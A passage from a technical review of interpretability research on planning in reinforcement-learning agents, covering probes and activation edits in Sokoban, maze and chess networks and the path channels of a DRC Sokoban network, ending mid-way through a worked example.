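| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
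| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

At layer 2, a probe that reads only the 32 numbers for one square predicts box pushes with a macro F1 of 0.93. Adding the surrounding squares improves this by only about 0.01, whereas it doubles the score of the probe on the raw board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the direction for each square at that square's position in its memory. The first layer fits this conclusion less well, because adding the surrounding squares raises its score for agent entry by about 0.08.

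The raw-board comparison is weak because, as noted earlier, a linear probe on the input can't combine walls, boxes and targets into a route. Still, the scores show that the network represents information about the rest of the episode in a form that a probe can decode with 160 weights. It is unclear how much of this information a larger network could compute from the board alone.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels, using the activations of all three layers at once and leaving out the first five steps of each episode. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Bush and colleagues' scores in the table come from standard levels, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe those probes as tested on simple toy levels. Bush and colleagues used handmade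 levels only for the interventions and most of the illustrations.

Both studies found box moves easier to decode than agent moves. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly works out where the boxes should go and then adds the agent's path. Most of the mistakes they noticed in the decoded routes were in the agent's path between pushes.

### Directions without a timetable

Bush and colleagues directly tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, yet these probes beat probes on the raw board by only a small margin, which suggests that the network does not store such a list.

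So the network appears to organise the future by place instead of by time. In the 3-by-3 example, its activations could encode that the agent will enter b1 from above and c2 from below, but not that these are the third and fifth moves. Following the path from the agent's position often recovers the order, but not where the path crosses itself or several paths start.

Probes that predicted only whether the agent would enter a square, or push a box off it, scored just slightly higher than probes that also predicted the direction. The gap should have been large if the network had marked the squares on a route without directions. When Bush and colleagues instead probed for the direction in which the agent would leave a square, or a box would arrive at it, the 1x1 probes' scores fell moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes. They expected this, since the agent pushes a box off a square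 by moving onto it.

### How the decoded routes develop

Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they used 1x1 probes to predict everything the agent would later do. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both variables in all three layers.

The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so a probe on the raw board would make the same predictions at every tick, and the improvement must come from the network's own computation. But the researchers trained the probes on activations recorded after the last tick of a move during ordinary play. Activations after the first tick of an episode may differ from these, so some of the improvement could come from the memory settling into its usual format rather than from better routes.

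Taufeeque and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They compared steps within pacing cycles with other steps at the same point in an episode. The box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a cycle, against 68% at the other steps. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 elsewhere. The number of squares with a decoded box direction also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 per step versus 1.37. So the agent tends to pace when the decoded route is still poor, and the route improves more quickly during pacing.

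Another test used levels in which extending a route should take a predictable amount of time. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a reward but seals the corridor. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the length-2 levels without extra thinking steps, but needed three to solve half of the length-14 levels. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent's predicted first move changed, and the agent pushed the first box out of the way.

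Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved early in training. For each version, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Versions with higher probe scores gained more from the extra steps. The correlation is strong, but both quantities rise during training, as would almost anything else the agent learns in that period. The rise in probe scores over the ticks and the corridor experiment are better evidence that the agent uses the extra time to compute routes.

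### Forward, backward and parallel search

The claims about how the network builds its routes are mostly qualitative. Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box directions as arrows on the board and watched how they changed between ticks or moves. In some levels the arrows extended forward from a box, and in others backward from a target until they met a box. Sometimes several routes grew in the same tick. They liken this to a parallel bidirectional search, which would suit a convolutional network because it updates every square at once.

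They present five examples of each pattern, in levels they designed to make the routes easy to see, and don't report how often each pattern occurs. A route could also seem to grow backward if the network computed all of it at once but its confidence rose first for the squares near the target.

Other examples suggest that the network evaluates routes. In one level, the first decoded route takes a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent from reaching another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then redirect one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a decoded route, the arrows moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in some levels but stayed on the old route in others.

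Taufeeque and colleagues disagree with Bush and colleagues about how much of this amounts to search. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They too saw one decoded route replace another, but they found no evidence that the network holds several complete plans at once, and they failed to decode a value for each plan. The number of thinking steps a level needed also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They conclude, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense. The network might instead improve a single route with learned rules of thumb, which would fit most of Bush and colleagues' examples equally well.

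This disagreement matters to the fused picture because a network that compared alternatives by their outcomes would need information about what follows from moves it doesn't make, while one that only repaired a single route could work with much less information.

The most suggestive examples come from levels with no agent. Nothing can push the boxes in these levels, so the correct label for every square is "never". The probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the routes vanished after many steps. These routes can't be accurate predictions of the agent's behaviour. They look more like paths a box could take. The same applies to routes that the network drops after a few ticks, since the agent never carries them out.

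These cases come closer than the probe scores to showing counterfactual information, but they are few, and some of the dropped routes were impossible. A transition model would have to give the right outcome for moves the agent rejects, and nobody has measured how often the dropped routes would have worked. The cases also don't show that the agent acts on what the probes decode. Bush and colleagues had to alter the activations to show that.

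### Other networks and another game

Sokoban suits DRC unusually well because both are organised as grids and each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated parts of their study with other networks, including a DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move, which makes it an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 5.3%. Probes decoded box pushes well from layers 6 to 8, but agent entries only from layers 8 and 9.

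They also trained a ResNet, which has no memory and passes each board through 24 blocks of layers. The 1x1 probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and those for agent entries until about the sixteenth. This order fits the suggestion that these networks work out the boxes' routes before the agent's path. The ResNet's results also show that future moves can be decoded from a network that doesn't remember earlier ones.

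Results were weaker in Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes had little success predicting the direction in which the agent would next enter each square over the rest of the episode. Bush and colleagues got better results when they limited the labels to the next 16 steps. Even then, 1x1 probes predicted which squares the agent would visit more accurately than which directions it would take. The agent also seemed to change its routes often. Predicting its own moves is useful to an agent in Sokoban, where nothing happens unless it acts, but in Mini PacMan a ghost can make such a prediction obsolete at any moment.

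### Agents with explicit plans

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares agents that plan explicitly, agents that plan implicitly (such as DRC), and agents that don't plan. Explicit planners search with a model of their environment, which produces a plan that an observer can read. Predictors trained on these plans predicted future actions considerably better than predictors trained on the other agents' activations, but the results for future events were more mixed.

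This is consistent with Bush and colleagues' failure to decode actions by time step. An explicit plan lists moves in order, but DRC's activations seem to give directions for squares, which a predictor has to convert into a sequence. A predictor can therefore have low accuracy on the agent's action four steps ahead and high accuracy on the direction a box will move, so a comparison based on the first may underestimate what the activations contain.

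### Predicting events in Dota 2

OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself, with a recurrent network controlling each of its five heroes. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders on the agent's hidden state to detect plans and subgoals. They report signs that the agent was planning towards subgoals minutes before it achieved them, and analyse the decoders' predictions qualitatively in matches against the world champions.

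A match has ten heroes, so a correct forecast of an event has to reflect the opponents' likely actions as well as the agent's own policy. Forecasting events is therefore a broader result than predicting the agent's own moves, but it is harder to interpret. If a team has gathered beside an undefended enemy tower, for example, a decoder could predict from a description of the scene that the tower will soon fall. The hidden state's contribution is the extra accuracy a decoder gets from it, compared with an equally powerful decoder that sees only the agent's current observation.

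### When present position predicts future position

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent model-free agents that forage in a large, partially observable arena. They could decode an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future from its hidden state. Wijmans and colleagues could beat chance only about ten steps ahead with their blind navigators.

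Position changes slowly, however, so a probe can predict future position well even if the agent has no plans. Suppose an agent wanders at random on a grid 100 squares wide, moving one square per step. Its horizontal position has a variance of about 100² / 12, or 833, across the arena. Over 100 steps, half of its moves are horizontal on average, so its horizontal position changes with a variance of about 50. A probe that reads only the present position and predicts that the agent will stay there would reach an R² of roughly 1 − 50/833, or 0.94.

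A foraging agent may stay near a patch of food for a long time, which makes its past and future positions easy to guess from its present one. A probe on the hidden state is therefore evidence of anticipation only if it predicts future position better than a probe given the agent's present position, direction of travel and current view. Journeys between distant patches would provide the clearest test, especially at points where the agent could go to either of two patches and its present position doesn't indicate which.

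### A robot model that learned from demonstrations

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) applies probes to OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot arm. The study represents each state as a vector. Probes predicted the difference between successive state vectors better from the model's activations than from the state vectors alone, which the study interprets as evidence of an internal world model.

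OpenVLA was trained by imitation, although the study introduces such models as trained with policy-based reinforcement learning. Its developers started from a pretrained vision-language model and trained it to reproduce the actions in about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, without rewards or value estimates. Anything its activations encode about the next state therefore comes from pretraining and imitation, and isn't evidence of what an agent learns from reward.

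## Changing the decoded activations to test whether behaviour follows

A probe can decode a future push from a Sokoban agent's memory even if the agent never uses that information to choose its moves. To test whether an agent uses what a probe decodes, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does next.

### Adding a vector and patching

Bush and colleagues edited activations with the weights of their own probes. To make the network represent "left" at a square, they added the probe's weight vector for "left", w, to the activations g at that square:

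g′ = g + w

Adding the weight vector for "left", w, to the activations g raises the logit for "left", w · g, by w · w, which is always positive. In the two-channel example used earlier, the activations were (2, 1) and the weights were (0.5, −1) for "left" and (1, 0.5) for "never". The logits were 0 for "left" and 2.5 for "never", so the probe predicted "never". Adding w once changes the activations to (2.5, 0) and raises the logit for "left" to 1.25, but the logit for "never" stays at 2.5 and the prediction doesn't change. Adding w four times gives activations of (4, −3) and raises the logit for "left" to 5, so the probe predicts "left". An edit can therefore be too small to change the probe's prediction. It can also be so large that the later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training.

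Activation patching needs no probe. A researcher runs the network on an altered input, such as a chess position with one pawn removed, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the network on the original input, replacing the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the output changes, the activations at that place carry information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. Patching doesn't reveal what that information is, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the researcher altered the input.

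### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Results about a location on the screen are the easiest to interpret. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that another team had trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 block in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The agent's choice depended partly on its straight-line distance from the cheese, even after controlling for the length of the path through the maze.

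A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels had high activations around the cheese. They replaced the activations of those channels with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most probable action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

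In another test, the researchers set a single activation in one channel to 5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are averages per move, so the chance of following a whole path can be much lower. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow it without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time.

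Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right-hand corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the agent. These asymmetries are a reason not to assume that adding or subtracting such a vector simply raises or lowers how much the agent wants something.

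The cheese channels are rather like the hen's call in Millikan's example, in that they vary with where the food is and lead the agent there. But the agent sometimes did not go to the edited location, just as it sometimes did not go to real cheese, so a location in these channels does not fully determine where the agent will go.

### Steering a Sokoban agent onto a longer route

The cheese's location is a fact about the maze, but Bush and colleagues decoded variables about what the agent will do. To test whether the agent uses these variables, they designed two types of level that it could solve by a short or a long route. In the first type, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can reach them by two paths. In the second, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by two routes. They drew 25 levels of each type, then reflected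 and rotated each one to make eight versions, for a total of 200 levels per type. When its activations are left unchanged, the agent takes the short route.

In each intervention, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to either the first square of the long path or the square where the fourth box stood, until the agent had made the corresponding move. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table gives average success rates over five sets of vectors.

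| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better in every comparison, but the random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path at layer 3, success rates varied so much across the five random sets (a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points) that at least one set must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Random vectors on the short route may disrupt the network's computation there, leaving the long route as the stronger candidate. If so, the box result at layer 3 is the most convincing of the six, because random vectors almost never worked there.

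The edits specified only one move on the long route, and the agent chose the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded route had also changed to the long one after four steps. The network seems to have completed a route from one altered part, not just followed instructions square by square. However, this doesn't require a transition model that covers every move the agent rejects. Once the agent has started down the long path and the network treats the short one as closed, the agent's ordinary policy may be enough to finish the level.

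### Smaller effects on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same kinds of variable on 24,000 cases from the hard set of standard levels. They edited the activations at the current square of the agent or box and checked whether the next move from that square went in the direction they had chosen. They report that they needed a more precise edit than plain addition to see effects on these levels. Their edit raises the logit for the chosen direction to a fixed target α:

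h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − p · h)

Here h holds the activations and p is the probe's vector for that direction. With α = 5, the formula changes the activations in the earlier example from (2, 1) to (4, −3). If the logit is already above α, the formula changes nothing. The intervention also sets the logits of the other classes to zero, so that the network would not represent two directions at the same square.

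The edits changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases, but the agent's own direction in only 7.1%. Box edits seemed to fail when following them would have made the level unsolvable, for instance by pushing a box against a wall the box would later have to leave. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% success rate would produce at least one success in 87% of cases, so the 82.5% figure is not in itself evidence that the agent was avoiding dead ends.

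When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor route, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. They suspect that this happened, and that some edits failed altogether, because they had changed only one square. The activations at other squares still encoded the old route and conflicted with the edit. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, marked squares along the short route as "never" throughout the episode.

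Bush and colleagues also had more success editing the agent's path, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues had more success editing the boxes' routes. The choice of levels may explain this difference. In the handmade levels, both paths lead the agent to the same boxes, so changing its path does not interfere with any push. On a hard level, a changed step may conflict with a box route that the edit has left in place. If the network works out the boxes' routes first and fits the agent's path around them, as Bush and colleagues suspect, the agent would tend to follow the unedited box route instead of taking the changed step.

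### Later moves in a chess network

In chess, unlike in Sokoban, a player's later moves depend on an opponent's replies. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero uses information about these later moves. They ran the network without Leela's search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through attention heads.

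Unlike DRC, the network was trained by supervised learning to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. As with AlphaZero's network, any look-ahead in it is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can learn from reward alone.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then gives mate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. They asked whether activations at h4 help the network choose the knight's move.

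They started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, and kept those that the full network solved. Simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough for the remaining puzzles, which numbered about 22,500. Many of these involved sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

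For patching, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that altered the full network's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network, so that the difference between the two versions of a puzzle would depend on something subtler than the number of pieces. They then patched the activations for one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

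Patching the destination of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The most influential square was the altered one in early layers, the third move's destination in middle layers, and the first move's destination in late layers.

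The network's output for the current position shows the move it will choose next but not the third move, yet the network uses information stored at the third move's destination square. Jenner and colleagues looked for how this information reaches the first move. An attention head has a weight for each ordered pair of squares, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. In one head in the twelfth layer, they set to zero only the weight, out of 4,096, that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

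Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they blocked information from leaving the third move's destination through the heads for the piece that would arrive there, except to the square the piece would come from, so the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached, which is closer to part of a transition model than a prediction of the next move would be.

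Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third move's destination. It scores each candidate square y by comparing the activations there with those at t, the destination of the first move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

The probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. It chose the correct square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for an untrained network. The accuracy is high partly because the researchers chose puzzles that had a single best line and whose first move the network had found. They didn't work out the exact procedure the network follows. They also looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't claim that the network compares several lines.

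### Seven moves ahead and a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* repeats these tests for the fifth move and the seventh, which is the player's fourth. It groups puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares.

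The effect of patching differed greatly between groups of puzzles. For the fifth move's destination, it was strong in 11223 puzzles but almost absent in 11233 puzzles. At both the third and fifth moves, the effect was largest when the opponent had just moved to the square of the player's previous move, and smallest when the player was about to move to the square the opponent had just moved to. This similarity suggests that the network reuses the same mechanism at different depths. The seventh move seemed close to the network's limit, since patching that move's destination had only a small effect and a probe could locate the square only slightly better than in an untrained network.

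Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no strong effect when the player's moves didn't also end on them. The network may hardly use this information, or it may use it in a way that patching a single square doesn't disturb.

The study then looked for signs that the network compares two lines. It selected 609 puzzles from about four million in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3 and was confident about the continuation of both. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This would be expected if the network used the continuation of each line to choose between them, and it is some evidence that information about moves the network does not choose affects its decision. Taufeeque and colleagues could not establish this for complete Sokoban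 plans. But the groups were small (those plotted had 36 to 111 puzzles each), and the study acknowledges that its results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Look-ahead that loses to a safer move

Information can influence a network's output without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* passed activations from Leela's intermediate layers through the part of the network that chooses moves, to see which move the network would have ranked first at each stage. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, the study found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

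The look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and probes located that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, setting the same attention weight to zero cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead raised the probability of the correct move, but something else had more influence on the choice.

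The study proposes that the network has learned a general preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. When the researchers scored each layer's preferred moves with Stockfish's formulas, the later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, the researchers shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

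On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same shift but failed 129 it had previously solved. With the shift, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before. Making the network bolder therefore helps even where there is no sign of a forgotten solution, probably because puzzles often reward sacrifices. The 71.7% supports the safe-play explanation, but boldness might have helped on some of those puzzles for other reasons.

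The training objective did not cause these errors. The search that supplies the network's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. So a network can contain information that favours a move, and even assign a higher value to the resulting position, without choosing that move.

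A rat or an agent that fails a devaluation test might likewise contain accurate information about which outcome follows, but have a habit or some other preference that overrides it.

### Predicting a move and bringing it about

In ordinary Sokoban play, a decoded "right" at a box's square could be a prediction that the box will next leave that square to the right, or an instruction to push it that way. A probe's score cannot distinguish the two, because accurate predictions and effective instructions both match what the agent goes on to do.

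Editing the decoded activations can test whether they guide the agent's behaviour or only describe it. Bush and colleagues edited the network's memory to represent a different route from the short one the agent was about to take. If the activations had only described the agent's future behaviour, the agent would have taken the short route anyway. Instead, it usually changed its behaviour to match the edit.

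The same activations therefore predict a move and help cause it, as one would expect of a pushmi-pullyu representation. In this respect they are more like intentions than like the hen's call. This double role makes the steering results hard to use as evidence against the view that description and direction are fused. The results show that the agent uses information about where boxes will go, but they also show that this information helps direct its behaviour, so it isn't an example of pure description.

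However, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent did not always follow the edited representation, and it abandoned poor routes once the editing stopped. People revise their intentions in much the same way when they notice an obstacle, whereas Millikan's chick goes where the call directs it. For the network to revise a route sensibly, some of its activations must carry information about the board that the route does not contain.

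The other two networks offer better candidates for description. What a rook could attack from h4 depends on the position and the rules, and would be the same for a player who wanted to lose. Leela's network uses this kind of information, though it learned from searches that applied the rules. The maze agent learned from reward alone, and its channels track where the cheese is. But the effect of editing those channels has two possible explanations. The agent may still be seeking the cheese but have the wrong location for it, or it may have a new destination. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the agent would take the same path either way.

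None of these interventions changed the agent's objective. An experiment could do so by training a maze agent to reach or avoid the cheese depending on a signal, then editing the same channels under each signal. If the agent approached the edited location under one signal and avoided it under the other, the activations could not simply be an instruction to go there.

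## Reading the planning mechanism from a Sokoban network's weights

Editing a Sokoban agent's memory can change its route, but it doesn't reveal how the network computed the original one. Finding that out requires studying the weights, which determine how activations depend on one another and stay the same from level to level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, studies the roughly 1.3 million weights of a DRC(3,3) network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained this network for their 2024 study of pacing. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier version of the analysis.

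### The 96 channels

Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, so its hidden state consists of 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. Taufeeque and colleagues watched every channel while the agent played, proposed labels and tested them. They call 59 of them path channels, because a strong activation at a square marks a future move from that square. For example, if a "box right" channel is strongly active at c2, the agent will push a box right from c2. The other 37 include entity channels, which mostly mark targets and sometimes boxes or the agent.

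To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the squares' current contents and the moves later made there. They then repeated the regression without the future moves. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| Group | Channels | Present contents and future moves | Present contents only |
|---|---|---|---|
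| Box movement (path) | 20 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent movement (path) | 10 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Several directions combined (path) | 29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | counted with agent movement | counted with agent movement |
| Next action, across the whole board | 4 | counted with agent movement | counted with agent movement |
| Entity | 8 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| No label | 21 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

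The present board accounts for nearly everything the regression can predict about the entity channels, but for much less of what it can predict about the box channels. However, the regression can't detect a present fact that involves several squares, just as a 1x1 probe on the raw board can't.

The path channels also encode roughly when each move will happen, which Bush and colleagues' probes for individual future actions had largely failed to find. Short-term channels mark moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels mark moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can represent two moves from the same square. Suppose one box will pass through a square going right, and another will later pass through it going down. A long-term "down" channel becomes active there well in advance, while the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. Once the first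 box has gone, the inhibition ends and the short-term "down" channel becomes active.

The inhibition works through the gates of the ConvLSTM layer. Taufeeque and colleagues approximate a channel's activation h at a square as

h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j)

The candidate value i lies between −1 and 1, j is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of i gets through, o scales the result and μ is a constant. In the example, the short-term "right" channel pushes j towards 0 in the short-term "down" channel. The formula leaves out most of the layer's cell state, a second store of memory. When the researchers replaced that store with its average at the start of each step, performance fell by 21%, so the approximation isn't exact. But when they did the same to i, j or o, the agent solved no levels.

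The network converts box routes into moves in several stages. An agent channel for "down" copies the corresponding box channel, shifted one square up, where the agent has to stand to push the box down. Agent channels also extend paths from the agent to the boxes. Four channels then isolate the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread it across the board, where the output layers read it. In this network, the boxes' routes come before the agent's path, as Bush and colleagues suspected.

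### Erasing and editing channels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels store a route from one step to the next by erasing the long-term memory of one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network would compute from the previous board if it started with an empty memory.

Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The network therefore stores most of the route in the path channels.

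The experiment doesn't show that the entity channels are unimportant. Targets never move, so the network can compute their positions from a single board, and that information remains after the replacement.

The researchers also edited channels according to their labels at 10,000 moves in recorded play. They counted how often they could make the agent take some alternative move. Edits succeeded in 99.7% of cases for the channels that spread the next action across the board and in 98.9% for those that isolate it at the agent's square. These channels are so close to the output that a failure would have been surprising. The scores for the path channels are more informative, especially beside those of the 2024 probes:

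| Edited | Using the channel labels | Using the 2024 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The difference for boxes is small compared with the error margins of 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and the probe scores come from the hard levels. The difference for the agent is much larger. Even 53.2% may be an underestimate, because the agent channels control the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

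In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues set two conditions for calling a plan causally represented. A simple probe must be able to decode the plan, and changing the activations must change the plan to match. A probe that predicted which box the agent would push next met only the first condition. Its F1 was 74.2%, but edits based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 5.5% of cases. The team considered the box-direction probe strongly causal, the agent-direction probe mildly causal and most of the others little more than predictive.

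A probe is trained only to predict, so it can predict well but steer badly. It can rely on channels that copy a route or combine several directions, and editing those channels may have little effect on the ones that control the move. The probes may also have been at a disadvantage because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. A probe that reads and edits a single square could miss the place where a channel marks that square's move, whereas edits based on the labels can allow for the shift. Both explanations are conjectures, but they would fit the large gap for agent movement.

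One of the paper's weaker claims is also based on predictive accuracy. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's moves only through short-term path channels, because several short-term channels predict the next action almost perfectly. This accuracy shows that the short-term channels contain information about the next action, but it doesn't rule out the unlabelled channels affecting the output by another route.

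### How the network builds a route

The network's convolutional layers apply the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board. A kernel that connects the "box right" channel to itself can therefore make activation at any square raise activation at the square to its right.

The kernels of the encoder, the part of the network that receives the image, start partial routes at both boxes and targets. For each box, they activate path channels at squares that lie in the channel's direction from the box. For each target, they activate the channels at squares from which a push in that direction would bring a box towards the target. For example, the square below a target becomes active in a "box up" channel.

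Extension kernels then lengthen the routes. Linear extension kernels continue a route in the same direction, one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Turn extension kernels pass activation to the channel for another direction, which lets a route bend. The linear kernels have larger weights, so routes tend to bend only where they can't continue straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations in the path channels, which stop a route from passing through those obstacles. The extension kernels carry these negative values back along the route, as they do positive ones, and the route's last few steps fade. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking because another route can then develop from an earlier square.

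If channels for two directions are active at the same square, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one of them. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and inhibits those for other directions, so a small advantage grows until only one remains active. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, which protects moves that the agent will need later. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and boxes, and it cancels the activation for that move.

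### A short route worked by hand

Suppose a level has columns a to d and rows 1 to 3, with walls all around. The agent is at a2, the box is at b2 and the target is at d3. The only other obstacle is a wall at c3. The agent can push the box right twice, walk round below it and push it up onto the target. But if it pushes the box up first, the wall at c3 blocks the way.

This example uses invented weights to keep the sums simple. A linear extension kernel passes on 0.8 of a neighbour's activation, and a turn kernel passes on 0.4. The sums include only these two routes. At the start, the box sets the activations of "right" and "up" at b2 to 1 each, the target sets "up" at d2 to 1, and the wall sets "right" at c3 to −1.

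In the first update, "right" at c2 receives activation from both ends of the successful route, 0.8 from "right" at b2 and 0.4 from "up" at d2, for a total of 1.2. This completes the route, which goes right at b2, right at c2 and up at d2. On the other route, "right" at b3 gets 0.4 from "up" at b2 and −0.8 from the wall, for a total of −0.4.

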